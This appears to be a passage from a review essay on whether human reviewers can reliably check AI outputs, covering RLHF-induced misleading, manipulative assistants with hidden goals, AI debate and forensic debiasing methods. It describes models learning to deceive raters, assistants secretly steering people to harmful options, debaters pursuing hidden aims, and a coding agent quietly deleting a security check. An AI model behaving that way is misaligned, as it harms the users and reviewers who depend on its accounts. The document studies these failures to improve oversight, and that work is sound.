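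Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on exam questions, participants sent an average of 5.6 messages when they ended up wrong and 4.5 when they ended up right. A second dataset from the same researchers showed the same pattern, but the story questions did not. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

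An invented example shows how well a person can do by asking a chatbot only when they don't know the answer. Suppose they know 40% of the answers. If they guess the rest from four options, they will score 40% + (60% × 25%) = 55%. If they instead ask a chatbot that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, they will score 40% + (60% × 60%) = 76%. These scores are close to the real ones, even though this person never caught an error by examining what the chatbot said. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 97%, only two points better than the chatbot alone.

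The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if people examined the chatbot's replies carefully. The reanalysis therefore shows only that Bowman and colleagues' results can be explained without careful questioning, not that careful questioning is useless. In the conference version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues also caution that their negative results cover only the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

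### Answers trained to win approval

None of the systems in these experiments had been trained or told to win over the participants judging them. The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded convincing answers. The judges were 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and ten students experienced in Python. The researchers tried both a reward built for the reading task and a general reward based on the preferences of chatbot users.

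| Training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after | All answers that judges misjudged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The judges remained careful. They were paid more for correct decisions, used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

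Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original code cut each story off so early that, for 86% to 88% of the reading questions, the model didn't get enough text to work out the answer. The reward model got none of the story. A model trained this way can still learn to give convincing answers, even though it can't learn to give correct ones. When they reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

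Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but showed both models the full story, used a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose without a gain in accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

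Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three kinds of training and did not have people judge the results. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about 30% of the task descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that judges struggled with. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

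In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that training software commonly cuts text short. They had deliberately kept the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document.

The criticism is strong enough that the percentages should no longer be used to measure the effect of ordinary RLHF. But the judges still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they could consult the full passage or run the program. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward depends on how convincing an answer is and hardly at all on whether it is right. The same could happen without faulty code, on any task too difficult for raters to check. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

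A much larger project found a similar trade-off in political argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked by getting the models to give more information. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

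These participants were members of the public discussing politics, where a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake, so the accuracy result matters more for reviewers. Someone who checks one or two facts in a long, detailed rationale may be reassured, even though a rationale written to persuade is more likely to contain errors elsewhere.

### Systems told to mislead

Experiments on deliberate deception are most informative when the questions have known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while either a human paid to persuade them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, raising scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. An analysis of the wording suggested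 that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.

Claude's influence weakened over repeated conversations, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Reviewers may read the same system's output hundreds of times, so they could also become harder to persuade, but the quiz was much shorter than a working week. Anthropic's testers became worse at noticing dangerous commands over a long session, so familiarity may also make reviewers less attentive.

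Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied AI assistants with hidden motives in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help, another had secret instructions to steer people towards one harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

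In the purchasing decisions, 61% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative assistant, compared with 28% after a conversation with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%, which is still a large gap.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Many people ended up with a worse choice even after talking to the helpful assistant, so without that comparison, all the shifts would have looked like the result of manipulation.

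The list of tactics made little difference to how often people chose a harmful option, but it did make the manipulation easier to notice. Among people making purchasing decisions, 29% of those using the assistant with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those using the manipulative assistant without it and none of those using the helpful one. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. These percentages are rough because each group had only about forty people. The decisions were also imaginary, and all the assistants had information about each participant's personality, which a coding agent would not normally have about an engineer.

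Akbulut and colleagues used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a harder comparison. Their control group read cards with one-sided information, so the model had to be more persuasive than the cards. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive.

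On public policy, both versions changed people's views more often than the cards did, and neither was clearly better. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for manipulative tactics and found them in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. On health, the results were mixed. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a company that tests its safeguards on reviewers in one country shouldn't assume they will work equally well in another.

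In all these experiments, the researchers gave the model the goal of misleading people. The results show what a system with such a goal can do to people, but not how often a coding agent would adopt one by itself.

### Would experts do better, and would newer models do worse?

Almost none of the participants were professional reviewers working in their own field. Expertise should help most when it includes knowledge that the AI system lacks. For example, the login engineer's colleague who built the password limit may notice at once that it is gone, however good the rationale is. General experience seems to offer less protection. The judges in the programming experiment knew Python and could run each program, but they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after its training. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, professional experience in medicine or law did not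 predict better answers, though few participants had such experience.

Willingness to think hard may matter too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who disliked mentally demanding tasks tended to be easier to persuade. An organisation could try to hire reviewers who enjoy such tasks, but a tired reviewer with twenty changes waiting may behave like someone who dislikes them.

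Newer models are also persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of four leading models on 6,157 people in November 2025. The researchers left out human persuaders because an earlier generation of models had already outperformed them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect (0.187) and Grok 4 the smallest (0.118), but the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be small.

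Some ways of checking also become less useful as models improve. Many of the people who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes did so by getting it to contradict itself. That would not work on a newer model that is wrong but consistent, or on one that is deliberately deceiving them.

The value of a review also depends on how accurate the model is. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues avoided about 38% of the model's errors but failed to accept about 18% of its correct answers. If reviewers did the same with a coding agent that made 95 sound changes and five faulty ones, they would catch about two faulty changes and reject about 17 sound ones. Reviewers would probably learn to reject fewer changes if the agent was usually right, but they might then miss more faults.

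These reviewers would make the right decision much less often than if they approved everything. But in code like the login system, a missed fault does far more harm than a needless rejection. At the rates in this example, the review is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about nine times as much harm.

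## Does hearing the opposing argument protect the reviewer?

Nothing in the agent's rationale would lead the engineer to the missing password limit. A second AI system that wins by showing the change is unsafe has a strong incentive to find the deleted lines and point them out.

Cross-examination in court and debate between AI systems both depend on misleading arguments being easier to expose than to defend. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) summarises their condition for its success: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, so a single contradictory fact can expose it. But the opponent has to find that fact, the judge has to see why it matters, and refuting a one-sentence claim can take a page.

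### A debate about the login change

Suppose the engineer is deciding whether the login change is safe to merge. The organisation assigns one AI system to argue that it is and an equally capable one to argue that it isn't. Under the rules Michael and colleagues used, the engineer first writes down a probability, say 90%, that the change is safe. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. The defender writes that the change fixes the root cause and passes every test. The opponent quotes four deleted lines and explains that they limited password attempts.

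The engineer lowers their estimate to 50% and asks whether anything else limits the attempts. Both debaters have now read the opening statements and the question. The defender answers that the company's firewall blocks repeated logins. The opponent quotes the firewall's settings, which contain no such rule. The engineer lowers their estimate to 5% and ends the debate.

Each side can see and answer the other's arguments, which isn't possible when a second AI system advises the reviewer privately. However, the example is a favorable case for the method because the opponent knew where to look, the evidence was short enough to quote, and the engineer didn't stop after the opening statements.

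### Opposing experts in court

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". When a scientist presents a flawed study to a jury, the other side can question the scientist or call its own expert.

An opposing expert could make jurors more discerning or just more suspicious. In a hypothetical example, jurors believe 70% of sound studies and 60% of flawed ones. If an opposing expert's criticism changes those rates to 70% and 30%, jurors have become better at telling sound studies from flawed ones. If it changes them to 45% and 35%, jurors trust both kinds less but are no better at telling them apart, because the gap is still ten points.

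Levett and Kovera tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), varying the quality of an expert's research and whether an opposing expert testified. The opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at spotting flaws in the research. Perhaps jurors who can't follow a dispute about method learn from it only that experts disagree.

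Cross-examination can bring out a useful fact, such as the number of local men who could have left the hairs in Kaye and colleagues' filmed trial. But in Garrett and Mitchell's fingerprint studies, an admission of possible error had as much effect when the examiner volunteered it as when cross-examination drew it out. The information seems to have mattered more than the confrontation. So an organisation that already knows its agent's error rate can disclose it, and an opponent is most useful for finding problems that nobody knew to ask about.

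In most AI debate experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, exactly one of which is right. Distrusting both debaters equally doesn't help the judge choose, so any rise in accuracy reflects a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Arguments that made no difference

In early experiments, people wrote the arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, using up to three excerpts as support. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

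Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments, though the arguments had no clear effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the weaknesses in the other side's case.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Its 16 judges, chosen because they had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. When abstaining earned little, judges with only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results showed no sign of a benefit.

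These judges could look at the story themselves, so the debaters had less to add. A reviewer who has the evidence and enough time to read it may not need a debate.

### Quotations the judge can trust

Michael and colleagues withheld the story from their judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and short excerpts that the software certified as genuine. The debaters were people too, mostly from New York University's debating team, because the researchers wanted to know how the method would work with skilled arguers. The stories were fiction, so judges could rarely do better than guess before reading the arguments.

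The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human arguers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that chance could easily explain.

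GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one, but only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were weak enough to be recognized as false. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues infer that debate becomes more valuable as the arguers become more skilled. That is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison between people and one 2023 model, and the researchers added the consultancy and AI conditions partway through the project.

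Consultancy and debate tended to fail for different reasons. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Debate largely solved that problem, but in 46% of the failed debates the honest debater overlooked evidence that would have helped. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides. An organisation could prevent that error by requiring another round.

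AI debaters did better in a larger study. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument, from which another model picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges had passed a selection stage and practised for weeks. They answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. People who can read the full story score about 89% on questions like these. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

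Whenever a debater quoted the story, software checked whether the exact words appeared in it and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. To see how much this mattered, they reran the debates with an AI judge and changed what the debaters could submit. The judge was less accurate when debaters could submit only arguments, because the dishonest side could lie more freely. It was most accurate when they could submit only quotations, and adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate. Similarly, excerpts had helped the workers in the 2022 experiment, but arguments had not.

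This is good news for anyone who can't run a full debate, since verified quotations are easy to produce. Software can confirm that the lines an agent quotes are in the proposed change, or run the tests again and attach the result. But a verified quotation can still mislead by what it leaves out. Software would mark "All 212 tests pass" as verified, and an opponent would still have to quote the deleted lines to show the omission.

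Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, the dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't tell. Debaters arguing about whether a design will still work in five years would have much less to quote.

They also tested the effect of more persuasive arguers, again with AI judges. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. If this held during training, rewarding a model for convincing people would push it towards the truth, whereas the danger in RLHF is that this reward pushes it away. However, developers had already trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan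 and colleagues don't know whether debate would work with models that are willing to deceive.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have opinions, whereas hardly anyone has one about an obscure science fiction story. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing homemade masks with surgical ones, then judged again after hearing from either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant. The AI systems had reference sources to cite.

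| Participants | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy in both groups by about seven points. The gains reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The 15.2-point gap is large mainly because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate. The 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant.

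Debate was most useful for protecting answers that were already right. In the mainstream group, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Debate was not reliably better than consultancy at correcting people who started out wrong. Among participants who were initially very confident, consultancy corrected slightly more wrong answers, although chance could explain the difference. This suggests that debate may do more to stop a bad rationale from overturning a reviewer's sound judgement than to correct a wrong one.

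*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person saw only one exchange, so nobody could get better with practice. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

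The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below chance on a two-way choice and could have gained almost nine points by ignoring the debate and guessing at random. The published percentages imply about 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The evidence for a real benefit is stronger when it includes the people who read a debate before discussing it with others. Across both sets of participants, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is clearly better than chance.

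Talking it over afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining separate votes, with more weight for confident voters, gave the right answer for 65.3% of groups. This fits the mixed record of jury deliberation.

Checkable evidence may explain why people reached 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment but only about 60% or 70% in these two. Nearly everything the judges of the story debates needed was in a text that the debaters could quote word for word. The participants in the COVID-19 study saw citations to scientific articles, which are harder to check, and those who read about mirror life had no system of word-for-word quotation. Khan and colleagues' own tests would lead us to expect this explanation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. For example, the judges of the story debates also had weeks of practice.

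In most of this work, the debaters had never trained against a judge. Carro and colleagues describe two recent experiments in which the debaters did. In one, training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. These results may not carry over to human judges, whose weaknesses may be different.

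### Compared with what?

Debate beat consultancy in most of these trials, but consultancy is an easy method to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this is because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it that way to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones. A coding agent in practical use is right far more than half the time.

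The results from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Combining their published figures for each kind of session, participants ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If a consultant is right in a share *q* of cases, and people respond to it in the same way, then

accuracy with a consultant = (q × 84%) + ((1 − q) × 37%).

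At q = 50%, this gives the 60% that the researchers observed. At q = 90%, it gives 79%, which is higher than the 70% that people achieved after a debate. The two methods break even when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. (People who knew the adviser's record would trust it more, and they could use the same record in judging a debate, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over.)

An organisation that wants the highest average accuracy from an honest, reliable agent may therefore gain nothing from debate. If it fears sabotage, only people's accuracy when the adviser is wrong matters, and 37% is very poor.

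The comparison is still worth making because most reviewers work under something like consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. One example is the engineer reading a single rationale for the login change.

Kenton and colleagues made the comparison more realistic by letting the AI systems choose which answer to defend. The judges were also AI models, so the results may not hold for people. The judges believed a consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued the other side, they followed right choices slightly less often and wrong choices much less often, which is worthwhile wherever mistakes do serious harm.

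The same study also compared debate with no AI help, which is a stricter test. Debate clearly did better only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, coding and logic questions that the judge could read in full, debate had a small advantage or none. Code review falls somewhere between the two cases, because an engineer can read the forty changed lines but may not know the rest of the login system.

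It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the two sides responding to each other, rather than from hearing both cases. Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated these effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using an AI model as judge. In what they call double consultancy, the judge hears a separate case for each answer, and neither side responds to the other.

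| | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On hard questions, it accounted for 5.3 of the nine points, and the chance to reply accounted for the other 3.7. Two separate arguments are simpler to arrange than a debate, but the evidence for them from human studies is weaker. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit, and Recchia and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy.

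All of these experiments also make the two answers equally likely to be right. Suppose instead that reviewers judge debates about 100 changes, of which five are faulty, with the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured, and that this accuracy holds for both sound and faulty changes. They would catch about four of the faulty changes and reject about 11 of the sound ones. At the rates from Recchia and colleagues' first study, they would do much worse, catching roughly two faulty changes and rejecting 17 sound ones. But even with 88% accuracy, most rejections would be mistakes, so when the side defending a change loses the debate, it would help to examine the change more closely rather than reject it outright.

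Debates also take time. A session in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes, so an engineer with twenty changes waiting would need more than three and a half hours to debate them all. It makes sense to reserve debates for the riskiest changes.

### The right verdict and the wrong impression

Accuracy measures whether the judge picks the right answer to the question under debate. The judge may also form other beliefs during the debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a correct verdict doesn't determine what those beliefs will be.

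Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose it is, and a debater can choose which true facts to present. It could point out that the main beams have rusted through, the owner skipped the last two inspections, and repainting is six years overdue. Or it could point out that a support has cracked, last spring's flood was the highest on record, and the water washed away part of the riverbed. Either set of facts wins the debate and leads to the correct verdict. But a reader given the first set will think the owner neglected the bridge, while a reader given the second will blame the flood.

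Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as maximising

task success + λ × hidden aim.

Task success is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses. The hidden aim is any other effect the debater might be optimizing for, and λ (lambda) is the weight it places on that effect. If λ is zero, the debater optimizes only for winning. But when several arguments are equally likely to win, even a tiny weight on the hidden aim can determine which of them the judge reads.

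To make the problem calculable, they assume the hidden aim is to reveal information about a side issue, such as the cause of the damage. They measure how much reading the debate reduces uncertainty about that issue, beyond what the question alone reveals. If neglect and flooding are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit, as in a coin toss. The debate has revealed about 0.19 bits if someone who read it could then name the true cause 75% of the time, and the whole bit if they could name it every time.

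This is an imperfect measure of manipulation. Revealing the true cause of the damage may be harmless or even helpful. A debater that hinted at neglect regardless of the true cause would score zero, because its hints would reveal nothing about the cause, but it might still mislead many readers. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative aim, bringing the reader's beliefs close to a chosen target. This is closer to what a reviewer should worry about, but their theorems don't cover it.

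The theorems concern a formal kind of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. After a challenge, the verifier compares the report with a sample of human judgements. Any estimate from a sample contains random error, so the rules have to tolerate small discrepancies. Holland and colleagues prove that this tolerance lets a debater pursue a hidden aim. A slant too small to affect the verdict can still reveal information, which adds up over many rounds.

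The proposed remedy is a consistency check, which lets the challenger also dispute the average error over a recent run of reports. Random errors in both directions tend to cancel out, so averaging over 100 reports makes them ten times smaller while leaving a steady slant unchanged. The verifier can then detect a slant a tenth the size of one it could detect in a single report. With this check, a debater who is right and reports without a slant still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a steady slant above the threshold wins less than 1% of the time. However, the verifier has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only steady slants above the threshold.

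The result is theoretical, and no experiment has tested the check on people or real AI systems. The check would also be hard to apply to the login debate, because an argument in English is not a series of numbers whose errors can be averaged. But an organisation could look for the underlying problem directly by having engineers each read one of several winning arguments against the same faulty change, then asking what they now think of the team that wrote the original code, or how closely they would check the agent's next proposal. If their answers depended on which argument they had read, the debates would be influencing their opinions beyond the verdict on the change.

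## Does it help to see less, or to judge before seeing the AI's view?

An organisation could give the reviewer less to read than a debate does by withholding the agent's rationale, either entirely or until the reviewer has formed a judgement. The engineer would then study the forty changed lines without first reading that the change is "safe to merge", and would have to work out alone why it removed the lines limiting password attempts.

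Forensic scientists have developed both remedies further than anyone else. Like reviewers, forensic examiners are specialists who judge ambiguous material, and they often learn things about a case that could sway them.

### Examiners who contradicted themselves

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used this mistake to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the following year. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked them to ignore that and judge only the prints. In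 fact, each pair came from an old case in which the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier.

Only one examiner declared a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two experienced examiners who knew nothing about the study had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The study included only five people, too few to show how common such reversals are. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Nobody re-examined old prints without hearing the story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the reversals. The story was also unusually strong, because anyone who believed it would think they already knew the right answer.

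The figure was lower in a follow-up, where examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. The problem extends beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

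Asking the five examiners to ignore the story did not protect most of them, which is consistent with what happens when judges are exposed to excluded evidence. A laboratory can often keep the story from the examiner instead.

### Looking at the trace first

A confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints look alike, so the examiner doesn't need to know about it. Some laboratories restrict such information, for example by having a case manager read the whole file and pass on only what the examiner needs.

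Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate, since a suspect who has confessed is more likely to have left the print. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who modelled the effect of irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match. In his model, even a small change in the threshold could greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

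People can also end up counting the same evidence twice. If a confession persuades an examiner to call a doubtful print a match, the jury hears about both the confession and the match, and may treat them as independent. Similarly, when an engineer approves a change because the agent sounded sure, their manager sees two favourable opinions, although the second largely repeats the first.

A case manager can't withhold everything that might bias an examiner. The examiner has to see the suspect's fingerprint eventually, but someone who has just studied it may start to find its features in a smudge from the crime scene. The 2008 letter *Sequential Unmasking* proposed a remedy for the same problem in DNA analysis, which Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, developed into linear sequential unmasking:

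1. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene alone and writes down what it shows.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in each part of that analysis.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's sample and compare the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but must record every change and keep within set limits.

The 2008 version allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues argued in 2015 that documenting a change exposes possible bias but doesn't prevent it. They suggested capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it.

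They also suggest that the rules for changing a judgement depend on the examiner's initial confidence. An examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but changing a confident one would trigger a blind review, in which another examiner looks at the trace without knowing what the first concluded. Alternatively, the laboratory could forbid changes to confident judgements. If the first analysis contained many doubtful judgements, several examiners could study the trace separately and agree on what it showed before any of them saw the suspect's sample.

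It is important that a second examiner not know the first conclusion, because an examiner who knows it may simply repeat it. In the Madrid case, the FBI's mistake was confirmed several times.

An expanded version of the method, LSU-E, covers expert decisions that don't involve comparing a trace with a suspect. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should see only relevant information and start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist would examine the body before reading about the case. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns these criteria into a worksheet for laboratories. The criteria can conflict, though. The agent's account of what caused the login fault is highly relevant to the engineer, but it is also the material most likely to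 bias them.

The 2015 letter lists five sources of biasing information. The examples below show how each might arise in a laboratory and in the login review.

| Source | In a forensic laboratory | In the login review |
|---|---|---|
| The trace itself | Threatening words in a handwriting sample | The agent's comments inside the code |
| Material for comparison | The suspect's own handwriting | The agent's account of what the code should do |
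| Information about the case | A confession | A remark that the manager is impatient |
| The examiner's expectations | Earlier samples of this kind usually matched | The agent's last fifty changes were sound |
| The organisation | Close ties with the police | Pressure to clear twenty changes by evening |

Withholding the rationale would deal with only part of this list. An agent can also put its arguments into comments and variable names, and the engineer can't review the code without reading it.

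### Does changing the order work?

Laboratories adopted these methods before anyone had tested them thoroughly. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards a more linear approach partly because of an official inquiry into the Mayfield error. In May 2026, *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology* (Stephens and Neal, 2026) announced that about 600 licensed evaluators would try a digital version on mock cases. The planned study is about how people use the toolkit, so it won't show whether the toolkit makes decisions more accurate.

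In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested the effect of order directly. They taught 308 people, most of them new to such work, to use part of a standard checklist for predicting whether a sex offender will commit another crime. The case was a fictitious offender whose correct score indicated a below-average risk. Some participants also read details that aren't part of the checklist but made him seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for his victim. All participants then said whether they would set his risk above, below or at the score.

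- Among people who never saw the extra details, 48% departed from the score.
- Among those who saw the details before using the checklist, 76% did.
- Among those who saw the details after using the checklist, 72% did.

Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the details therefore made a large difference, but postponing them made almost none. The evidence that order didn't matter was weaker when the researchers excluded the quarter of participants who had filled in the checklist wrongly.

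Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who helped to develop LSU-E, objected that the method would exclude irrelevant details altogether instead of showing them late. They also pointed out that, unlike these participants, real evaluators don't receive feedback on the correct score. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere say that psychologists usually have little guidance on which case information to consider, so they probably often use irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere add that German law requires a case-specific assessment, and they accept that they tested only one element of the method.

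They may have left out the most important elements. Participants filled in a checklist, but they never recorded their own estimate of the risk before reading the damaging details, and nothing limited how far they could depart from the score afterwards. This suggests that reading the code before the rationale will achieve little unless the reviewer also has to commit to a judgement in between.

### Radiologists who looked before the AI did

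Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested that kind of commitment on professionals doing familiar work. They showed 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI system gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the results and could then revise it.

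The AI is hardly more confident in a finding at 61% than in one at 59%, so a sudden rise in diagnoses at the 60% threshold should come mostly from the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who made their own judgment first reported 25% and 40%, so the jump was about half as large.

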